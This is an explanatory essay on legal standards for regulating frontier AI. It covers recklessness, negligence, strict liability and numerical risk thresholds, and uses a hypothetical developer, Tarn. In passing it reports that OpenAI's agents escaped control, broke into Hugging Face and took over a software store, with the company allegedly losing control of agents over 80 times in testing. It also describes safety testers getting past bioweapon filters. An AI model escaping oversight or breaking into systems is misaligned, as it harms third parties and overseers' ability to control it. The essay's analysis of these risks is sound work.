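Even a permanent ban might not last forever, because a later legislature could repeal it or people could break it. In Bostrom's extreme case, a ban lasts until someone can build a dangerous model on an ordinary home computer, and then nobody can enforce it. This objection is weaker against a ban on reckless conduct, because careful developers could keep advancing and society would see the intermediate models. But if several years passed before any developer could meet the standard, the ban would have much the same effect as a pause.

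### How likely a catastrophe is

Sanders and Casar want to imprison people who break their ban. Critics reply that nobody should go to prison because of a guess, and the experts' guesses differ widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected well-known figures' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, puts it at 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone giving such a number is "just making a wild guess". The AI researcher Yann LeCun gives no number, but considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

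Organised forecasts do not agree either. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. A newer panel, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), gave separate answers for slow and rapid progress.

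| Forecaster | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | "Doom", which people define differently | 99.99% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A catastrophic outcome | 10% to 25% |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Doom" | About 20% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 3%; middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38%; three-quarters at 1% or less |
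| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 10% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | The same | Median 2% |

Estimates of the risk vary partly because people are answering different questions and partly because of how those questions are worded. In a poll by the research group AI Impacts, half of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of the poll's question.

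Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better surveys would not help. AI has never caused an extinction, so forecasters cannot estimate the risk from past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. They also have no theory that predicts what AI companies and governments will do, whereas astronomers can use physics to estimate the risk from asteroids. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and their record on elections or wars is little evidence of how well they judge the risk of extinction.

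One of their examples compares two imaginary forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. So a forecaster could greatly exaggerate the chance of rare disasters and nobody would be able to tell.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on such numerical forecasts, because a government that uses force owes its citizens reasons they can assess. They do not object to private companies using the forecasts.

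Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) propose another way to prepare in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. This builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet. They also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended AI research on its own. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced, though the team plans to repeat the tests with newer models.

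Kapoor and colleagues criticise campaigners who treat slowing AI down as the main way to keep society safe. They expect powerful models to remain widely available, so they want institutions to reform and society to become more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm. In medicine, for example, they would ask how regulators could speed up drug trials instead of accepting slow trials as a given. In their view, making AI systems behave as intended is only one of several defences, and resilience is the most neglected.

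This would be a good programme with or without a ban, because better computer security and faster vaccine production would limit the damage from many kinds of attack. But resilience helps only if people survive and are able to recover, so it does not address the fear of extinction or a permanent loss of control. Reform also takes time, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves accept that slowing change can "buy valuable time". Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that if transformative AI is possible, governments must start now to build the capacity to manage it, because the work will take years.

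The argument from uncertainty also applies to developers. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can show that it is small. A developer that goes ahead is therefore acting on a disputed belief and imposing the consequences on people who may reasonably reject it. Governments should have to explain why they restrict a company, but the company also seems to owe the public some explanation for going ahead.

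Legislators would not have to settle the argument about extinction to pass a law aimed at smaller catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while members of the public gave 35%. The 50-death threshold is close to the one in SB 53. The forecasters most often expected cyberattacks, or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. In many such cases the company using the model might be at fault, and a ban on reckless development would not cover that company.

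Uncertainty therefore weakens some proposals more than others. A permanent ban forbids a whole type of system, so its supporters need to show that even careful development would be too dangerous. A law against reckless conduct can be enforced using evidence of what a particular developer knew and ignored, such as repeated alarms from its own monitoring tools. But Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies again if the law relies on a numerical limit for the risk of extinction.

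### Who would gain power

Bostrom worries that enforcing a ban on AI development would require a powerful system of control, which could push society in a totalitarian direction. He also warns that exemptions for national security would move AI work from companies to the military, where the public sees less of it, and could make an AI-assisted coup more likely.

A ban on reckless conduct would also let some companies develop AI and stop others, which could favour large companies because they can afford safety staff, testing and lawyers. Monitoring on the scale that OpenAI now uses could ruin a small competitor. People who publish model weights would find compliance especially hard because they cannot withdraw a model after discovering a danger. A total ban would not favour one company over another, but governments would need to watch far more closely for secret projects.

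According to Axios, Sanders argues that power is already too concentrated and that a "handful of Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide humanity's future. Rapid AI progress might make this worse. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. The median expert expected the number to stay at about two, China and Russia, but gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would also be authoritarian if AI progress was rapid. Some forecasters thought AI would strengthen surveillance and censorship. The question did not address a ban, however, and the police powers needed to enforce one could carry their own risk of authoritarian rule.

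Governments can interfere with AI companies without a new prohibition. On 12 June 2026 the US government used an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A statute could make this kind of power safer by requiring officials to publish their reasons and letting a court review them. It could also apply the same rules to the armed forces, although governments may resist that. Small developers whose models are far from the frontier could be exempt, much as SB 53 exempts smaller companies from some of its duties.

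## What "reckless" means in criminal and civil law

American juries already decide whether drivers, surgeons and manufacturers took unacceptable risks with other people's lives. Legislators could apply the same standards to AI developers, and some have tried. The usual starting point in criminal law is the Model Penal Code, a model statute published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. Many states have adopted versions of its definitions.

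### Levels of fault

Courts generally treat people more harshly the more clearly they saw the harm coming. From the most blameworthy to the least, the levels are:

- Intent, which the Code calls acting "purposely": the person wants to cause the harm.
- Knowledge: the person is practically certain that the harm will follow, even if they do not want it.
- Recklessness: the person knows of a serious risk and takes it without good reason.
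- Negligence: the person fails to take reasonable care, perhaps because they never noticed the risk.
- Strict liability: the person is responsible for the harm however careful they were.

Section 2.02(2)(c) of the Code sets out recklessness in more detail. To convict someone of recklessly causing harm, a prosecutor must prove five things beyond reasonable doubt:

1. The person's conduct created a risk of the harm.
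2. The risk was substantial.
3. The risk was unjustifiable.
4. The person was aware of the risk and went ahead anyway.
5. Going ahead was a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would have behaved, given the purpose of the conduct and what the person knew.

Someone who should have noticed the risk but did not is at most criminally negligent, and only if the lapse was gross. A person suing for negligence in civil court has to show only that the defendant probably failed to take ordinary care. The US Supreme Court observed in *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994) that "reckless" in civil law generally covers ignoring a risk so obvious that the person should have known about it, whereas criminal law generally requires actual awareness. A statute that punishes "reckless" development without defining the word therefore leaves room for dispute about what the developer had to know.

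Under section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code, a person who recklessly puts someone else in danger of death or serious injury commits the crime of reckless endangerment, even if nobody gets hurt. This is probably the closest thing in existing law to a ban on reckless AGI development, but it is a minor offence with a maximum sentence of one year.

American lawyers often assess negligence with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of keeping someone aboard (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Under this test, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden is less than P × L. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, P is the reduction in probability.

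### One developer, four versions

Tarn, a hypothetical developer, is about to release a new model. In tests, its safety team got past the filters meant to stop people from using the model to make biological weapons. In a memo to the chief executive, the team estimates a 0.5% chance that someone will use the model over the next year in an attack that kills 10,000 people. Better filters would cut the chance to 0.1% but take three months to build. A rival will launch a similar model next month, and Tarn expects the delay to cost $400 million.

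If each death counts as a $13 million loss, roughly the figure the US Department of Transportation uses to assess safety rules, L is $130 billion. The filters would lower the probability by 0.4 percentage points, so P × L is $520 million. That is more than the $400 million cost of waiting, so Tarn is negligent if it releases the model now. But the memo's initial probability is a guess, and a slightly lower guess of 0.3% would have reduced P × L to $260 million, so releasing the model would have passed the test.

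The answer also depends on what counts as a burden. Suppose $250 million of Tarn's loss is profit that would go to the rival instead. Society does not lose that money, so an economist would leave it out and put B at $150 million, plus whatever customers lose by waiting. Tarn might then be negligent on either estimate. Jurors rarely do this arithmetic. Judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful company would have done.

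The standards give different results depending on what Tarn knew, what it did and whether an attack followed.

| What happens | Criminal recklessness | Civil negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive reads the memo and releases the model; an attack follows | Possibly guilty | Probably liable | Liable |
| The same, but no attack follows | Possibly guilty of reckless endangerment | Not liable | Not liable |
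| The team bungles the test and nobody notices the flaw; an attack follows | Not guilty | Probably liable | Liable |
| Tarn builds and tests the better filters before release; an attack follows anyway | Not guilty | Probably not liable | Liable |

Tarn did not act with intent or knowledge in any of these versions, because it did not want an attack and a 0.5% chance is far below practical certainty. A law that punished only deliberate harm would almost never apply to an AI developer.

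If an attack follows, Tarn would argue that the attacker caused the deaths. That argument often fails if the attacker's crime was the danger the company should have guarded against. Negligence and strict liability in their usual forms require a victim who can sue, so they don't apply when no attack follows. A legislature that wants to stop Tarn before anyone dies has to make the release itself unlawful, or let a court or an official forbid it.

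### Whether a small chance can be "substantial"

Tarn's lawyers would argue that a 0.5% chance of harm is not a substantial risk. The Code sets no minimum probability, and courts do not require the harm to be likely. A drunk driver can be reckless even though most drunk drivers get home without killing anyone.

The Colorado Supreme Court dealt with this question in *People v. Hall* (2000), after a skier going too fast at Vail hit and killed another skier. A lower court had dismissed the charge of reckless manslaughter because death was not a likely result of skiing fast. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a risk can be substantial when the chance of harm is well below 50%, and that judges should consider the size of the harm as well as its probability. A jury later convicted the skier of the lesser crime of criminally negligent homicide.

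On that reasoning, Tarn's risk looks substantial. A 0.5% chance of 10,000 deaths amounts to 50 expected deaths, far more than any single skier or driver is likely to cause. But multiplying probability by harm gives strange results when the harm is human extinction. With about eight billion people alive, even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to eight expected deaths. Anyone who could imagine a way for an experiment to end the world could then call the experiment reckless.

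Courts have been unsympathetic to claims based on a tiny chance of catastrophe. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The court dismissed the case, and in 2010 an appeals court upheld the dismissal, finding only a "speculative fear of future harm". The ruling was about whether the men had the right to sue, so the judges did not have to define recklessness. Still, a judge would probably want some evidence for a tiny probability before treating the risk as substantial.

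AI developers could make a similar defence with some official support. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for California legislators by staff of the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, called the risks of frontier models "speculative and remote" for the moment, but accepted that the consequences could be catastrophic. The paper dates from May 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The defence is also weaker for a company in Tarn's position, because its estimate, though it may be rough, comes from a test in which people got past the filters.

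### What makes a risk justifiable

An ambulance driver who speeds towards a hospital creates the same danger as a teenager who speeds for fun, but jurors would judge them differently because under the Model Penal Code they must consider the purpose of the conduct. An AI developer can cite medical research, economic growth and better computer security as purposes of its work.

These benefits help Tarn less than they seem to, because Tarn could have delivered them three months later with better filters. The jury would have to decide whether getting them three months sooner was worth the extra 0.4% chance of an attack, not whether advanced AI is good for the world. A cancer patient might think it was worth it and someone living near the target of the attack might disagree, but neither had a say in the decision.

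Tarn might also argue that delay would have been pointless because the rival was about to launch. This argument is strongest if the rival's model is more dangerous and Tarn's release would draw customers away from it, because releasing the flawed model might then reduce the total risk. But if an attacker could use either model, a second unsafe model gives the attacker another chance. The rival could make the same argument about Tarn, and a jury that accepted it from both would excuse them both.

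Courts have long been wary of the defence that everyone else does it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Under the Model Penal Code, defendants charged with a crime of recklessness also cannot argue that they chose the lesser evil if their own recklessness helped create the emergency. A prosecutor could try to use this rule against a developer that blames its haste on a race it helped start, though it would be hard to prove that one company recklessly caused an industry-wide race.

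### Whether public warnings prove awareness

Most defendants accused of recklessness say they did not realise how dangerous their conduct was. The heads of AI companies may find that harder to claim, since several have spent years warning the public about the dangers of their own technology.

Four nonprofits relied partly on these warnings when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they want a court order to stop the companies from further developing their most advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". It also cites a Google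 DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and a statement Anthropic made to prospective investors two days before the suit that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The nonprofits are suing under California's unfair competition law and do not need to prove recklessness. A prosecutor who did have to prove it could use the quotations to show that the executives had thought about catastrophe and took it seriously. An executive who had publicly put the danger at 25% could hardly testify that they had never considered it.

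But recklessness requires awareness of the risk that a particular act creates, and most of these remarks are about AI in general. Altman made his the year OpenAI was founded, before the company had any models. An executive can also believe that AI as a whole is very dangerous and that their own company makes it less so, and several say roughly that. Tarn's memo would be much better evidence, because it concerns one model, one flaw and one decision.

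Relying on public warnings as evidence could also discourage executives from giving them. If speaking openly about risk became proof of guilt, company lawyers would tell everyone to stop, and the public and lawmakers would learn less. The same worry applies to internal memos, and a law that let companies escape liability by not knowing the risks could discourage them from testing at all.

In a large company, the people who know about a risk may not be the people who decide. For most serious crimes, the Code makes a company guilty only if its board or a senior manager authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the offence. If Tarn's memo never reached anyone outside the safety team, a prosecutor might be unable to convict either the company or its chief executive. A legislature could deal with this by requiring a named executive to read the test results and sign off on each release.

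### How bills have used these standards

California's vetoed SB 1047 relied on the language of negligence. Besides its ban on unreasonably risky releases, it would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to put safeguards in place against critical harm. An earlier draft had demanded "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, which critics in the industry thought too close to a guarantee. The final text told courts what to look at when judging a developer's care:

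- the quality of its written safety protocol
- whether it had actually followed the protocol
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks

None of these was conclusive, so a court could have found that Tarn was careless even though it had matched its rival's protocol, as Hand did with the tugboats. For a first violation that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, California's attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Governor Gavin Newsom's veto message mainly criticised the bill for selecting models by their size and cost, rather than for its reasonable-care standard.

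The similar release ban in New York's original RAISE bill was stricter than a ban on recklessness, because prosecutors would not have had to prove that the developer was aware of the risk. If Tarn's team had run the test badly and missed the flaw, the release could still have been illegal, even before any attack.

The version that became law dropped this prohibition but kept the publication and reporting duties, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. It also set up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The maximum fines are a tenth of those in the original bill: $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the final law, Tarn could release the model with its flawed filters if it met its publication and reporting duties, followed its own framework and did not mislead anyone.

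In February 2026, state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for critical harm unless it caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly". To qualify for this protection, the developer must have published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a report on the model's risks. The bill does not define "recklessly".

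A protocol needs to contain only high-level summaries of topics such as testing, safeguards and cybersecurity, and the developer may redact trade secrets. The bill sets no minimum standard of safety. If Tarn had published a protocol, followed it and carelessly missed the flaw, the families of the 10,000 victims could not recover damages from Tarn for negligence.

The threshold for critical harm makes this odder, because a careless developer could have to compensate the victims of an attack that killed 99 people but not the victims of one that killed 100. Critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from certain weapons or from AI acting without meaningful human involvement. Below those figures, ordinary liability law still applies.

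A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow certain European Union safety rules, or by signing an agreement that lets a US federal agency test its models. The bill would treat such a developer as having "complied with subsection (a)", the part that contains both the publishing duties and the exception for recklessness. This is probably meant to excuse the developer from publishing separate documents for Illinois. But a defence lawyer could argue that it also protects a reckless developer with a federal testing agreement, and the legislature should explicitly rule that out.

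The Future of Life Institute proposes almost the reverse in a model bill, summarised in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for harm above a similar threshold: 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The institute argues that they often could not, because the company holds the evidence about how its model was designed and tested. That is a serious problem for the Illinois bill, under which victims would have to show what the developer's staff were thinking.

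Courts have long applied strict liability to blasting and some other activities that remain very dangerous even when done carefully. They also apply a form of it to defective products, and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed over a death, combines product liability claims with negligence claims. Under the institute's bill, victims of a catastrophe would not have to show that AI fits either category. A developer could not defend itself by saying the model acted on its own. Anyone who published a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those involving versions that other people had modified.

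If Tarn had to pay for every death, it would have its own reason to do Hand's calculation. Better filters would cost it $400 million and reduce its expected payout by $520 million, so it would build them without a jury having to estimate the probability. This works only if Tarn could pay $130 billion. And because Tarn would be liable only after a catastrophe, it could legally release a model with a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people if it was prepared to face the claims.

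The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid anyone to build or possess a system with certain traits. In a November 2026 article for Reason, a libertarian magazine, Del Schlangen objects that the Act's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. If courts read "reckless" as the Model Penal Code does, a developer would be reckless if it consciously ignored a substantial and unjustifiable risk that its model would have a banned trait. Prosecutors would not have to prove any risk of catastrophe, because the legislature would already have decided that the trait was too dangerous.

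This is a demanding rule for engineers, who often cannot predict what a large training run will produce. The Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* compares the bill's 20-year maximum sentence with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But if the law punished only intentional violations, a company could train ever larger models and say each time that it had not meant to create the banned trait. The clause would be fairer if the bill specified which warning signs oblige a developer to stop.

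### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He is seeking civil penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

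California Attorney General Bonta alleges several levels of fault in *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Bonta accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and of deliberately removing protections during experiments. The complaint also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which is the language of negligence. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Ignoring the signs may have been reckless, while missing them was at most negligent. Bonta later used the harsher description, writing in a newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

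The facts known to outsiders so far fit both words. If OpenAI's incident leaders did not understand what the agents' message board meant, they may have lacked the awareness that criminal recklessness requires. The decision to resume testing in July is harder to excuse, because responders already knew that agents had taken over the software store. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the company did not disregard the risk, because it made repairs first. A jury would have to decide whether those repairs were a serious attempt to contain the agents or a quick fix to get the tests running again.

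Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This could matter a great deal in future cases because, unlike extinctions, these incidents can be counted, and a company that has lost control of its agents dozens of times can hardly claim that the next time was a surprise.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the state was singling the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. The state's allegations are unproven.

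Bonta can win without proving recklessness. California courts generally do not require proof of intent in unfair competition cases. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with the public's rights, so a judge would still have to weigh how serious the danger is against how useful the work is. When local governments in California sued manufacturers over lead paint, an appeals court in 2017 also looked for proof that the companies had known of the hazard when they promoted the paint. These laws are useful to the state because a judge can order a company to change what it does before the next attack. According to Claims Journal, Florida asked a judge in September for a similar order that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the judge had not ruled by mid-November.

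### Whether engineers could follow such a standard

An engineer deciding whether to start a training run cannot look up exactly which risks count as "substantial" or "unjustifiable". Critics of fault standards argue that people should be able to know in advance whether they are committing a crime, especially if they could go to prison for it. A vague rule might also scare careful developers away from useful work, while bolder ones go ahead and bet that a jury will side with them.

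The US Supreme Court has mostly rejected the argument that such standards are unconstitutionally vague. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), it struck down part of a sentencing law because judges had to assess the risk of an imaginary, typical version of a crime. But the Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a person actually did. Many criminal laws depend on such judgements of degree, and they have not stopped people from driving or performing surgery.

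Both sides can cite the Ford Pinto, a small car from the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture and burn when another vehicle hit it from behind. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford for a fatal fire. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the danger, and fixes would have cost only a few dollars per car. So courts can judge a company that went ahead after a failed test. But in 1980 an Indiana jury had acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over the deaths of three young women in another Pinto. The crash was different and the standard of proof was higher, but the two outcomes could still have left a Ford engineer unsure what conduct the law would punish.

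Hindsight makes recklessness harder to judge. In a 1995 experiment, the legal scholars Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three-quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who were told that a flood had happened thought the city had been negligent not to pay. Jurors who had just heard about 10,000 deaths would probably judge Tarn's 0.5% estimate the same way. A ban that applies before any harm occurs partly avoids this problem, because the court would judge the decision without knowing how it turned out.

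Critics are right that recklessness is harder to judge in AI development than in driving or surgery. Surgeons have professional guidelines and a long record of which operations kill patients, but AI developers have few agreed practices, and those change within months, so expert witnesses could disagree in most cases. A fault standard works best when the facts are clear, such as when a model fails the company's own test, staff report the result to the chief executive, and the company releases the model anyway. Legislators could help engineers by listing such facts in the statute, as SB 1047 did in general terms with its four considerations. In less obvious cases, a developer might not learn whether a training run was legal until years after it finished.

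## A maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe

A legislature could give engineers a clear limit by writing a number into the law. Development would be reckless, and so unlawful, if the estimated chance of a stated harm over a stated period was above a fixed maximum, such as one in a million a year for an event that kills more than 1,000 people. Courts would then not have to decide whether a risk was "substantial". Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have used such numbers for decades. But developers would have to estimate their own risk, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably for AI.

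### How aviation and nuclear regulators chose their numbers

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) says that in the United States, any failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing its flight and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft designers, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), calls for catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable".

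The aviation magazine Vertical traces the one-in-a-billion figure to accident records from the 1970s, when there were about four accidents per million flying hours. Aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or four per ten million hours, and the new objective was fewer than one per ten million hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, a large aircraft has perhaps 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that total, or one in a billion per flying hour.

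Testing an aircraft for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years, so engineers test the parts and combine the results. If three computers each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, provided that the failures are independent. Wrong assumptions can invalidate such a calculation. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly counteract a malfunction in the 737 MAX's new flight-control software, so it did not class the malfunction as catastrophic. The malfunction contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

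Koessler and colleagues report that Britain's nuclear regulator considers a plant unacceptable if its yearly risk of killing a member of the public is above 1 in 10,000, and "broadly acceptable" if the risk is below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, says the risk that a reactor accident will promptly kill an average person living nearby should be at most 0.1% of that person's risk of dying in other accidents. If other accidents kill about 1 person in 2,000 each year, the risk from reactors should be at most 1 in 2 million a year. Designers usually work with simpler targets. What Is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* gives these as a chance per year of less than 1 in 10,000 for damage to the reactor core and less than 1 in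 100,000 for a large early release of radiation.

The NRC's commissioners told their staff to call the safety goals "goals" and not limits, so missing one does not by itself make a plant illegal. A law that made it a crime to exceed a maximum probability would be much stricter. The record of nuclear power also gives some reason for caution. At least five large power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. That is more than twice the American target for core damage, though only one of the five was in the United States.

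### Why larger accidents need smaller probabilities

Most people would consider an accident that kills 1,000 people worse than a fatal car crash, so regulators often allow it a much lower probability. They can show the limits on an F/N diagram. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least that many people. The limit is a downward-sloping line, and an activity is unacceptable if its curve rises above the line at any point.

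Regulators have set very different limits on the probability of accidents that kill 1,000 people. Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for transporting dangerous substances. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. Some of the difference may reflect how much activity each limit covers.

How steeply the acceptable frequency falls as deaths increase matters as much as where it starts. The table starts from the British figure for 1,000 deaths and extends it with two invented slopes. For each tenfold increase in deaths, the acceptable frequency falls to a tenth of its previous value in the middle column and to a hundredth in the last column.

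| Deaths (at least) | Yearly limit, gentle slope | Yearly limit, steep slope |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 80 billion | 1 in 640 quadrillion |

Tarn, the hypothetical developer, had a safety team that estimated a 0.5% chance of an attack killing 10,000 people, which is 500 times even the looser limit. Building the better filters would cut the risk to 0.1%, still 100 times the limit. If Tarn had built those filters, a jury would probably have found it careful enough, but this rule would still prohibit it from releasing the model.

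The bottom row shows why legislators who want a limit for human extinction will have to choose it deliberately rather than simply extend an industrial safety line. An asteroid as big as the one that wiped out the dinosaurs hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. The more lenient line would require the risk from AI to be 800 times lower than that.

### Dividing a risk budget

One starting point is the limit of 1 in a million a year that many regulators apply to an individual's risk of death. If AI has a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone this year, each person's risk of dying that way is also 1 in a million. With 8 billion people alive, this would mean accepting 8,000 expected deaths a year, so it is hardly a timid limit. Suppose that a government adopts it for all AI development together:

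1. The total budget is a 1 in a million chance of extinction per year.
2. Five developers share the budget equally, so each gets 1 in 5 million.
3. Each developer carries out four large training runs a year, so each run gets 1 in 20 million, including the risk from using the resulting model.
4. If a run could lead to disaster in five separate ways, each way gets 1 in 100 million.

The chance that at least one disaster happens cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. So if every estimate is right, the total stays within the budget even when the risks are connected. Similarly, Koessler and colleagues describe how US rocket regulators replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, which is about the same total.

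*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) points out that total risk matters because society accepts the risk from all AI companies together. If the law only limited the risk from each run, the total risk allowed would double whenever the number of runs doubled. If the law fixed the total instead, someone would have to decide how much of it a new company gets, and established developers would have a reason to keep new companies out.

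Published forecasts are far above this budget. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Spread evenly over 78 years, these become about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is 49 times the budget, and 1 in 2,600 a year, which is 390 times the budget.

If the government set a looser limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the point at which Britain's nuclear regulator calls a risk unacceptable, the superforecasters' estimate would be about half the limit and the experts' would be nearly four times the limit. Whether AGI development counted as reckless would then depend on which group officials believed and on when the risk arose. If the superforecasters' whole 0.38% fell within a decade, the yearly risk in that decade would be nearly four times the limit. These forecasts cover AI from every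 source, including governments and developers that might ignore the law.

Developers often calculate only the "marginal risk" that a new model adds to what already exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers use different baselines for this. If Tarn's baseline includes its rival's dangerous model, Tarn can claim that its own model adds almost no risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that including competitors' expected models in the baseline could lead every company to behave recklessly because it expects the others to. A shared risk budget avoids this only if the baseline excludes the models of all the developers the budget covers.

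### AI proposals that leave out the number

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has asked companies to calculate what he calls the Compton constant, the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might set off a runaway fusion reaction. Arthur Compton later said he approved the test after calculating odds of "slightly less" than one in three million, according to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a Guardian article archived by News Sniffer.

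Tegmark's own estimate for highly advanced AI is 90%. In remarks reported by PC Gamer, he said, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He hopes that if several companies calculate the probability by an agreed method, the results will create political pressure for safety. He is demanding an estimate but does not set a maximum. The comparison with Compton also makes AI forecasts seem more rigorous than they are, because the physicists had equations for nuclear fusion and AI forecasters have no equivalent. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, later said the physicists had shown that the disaster was impossible, not merely unlikely.

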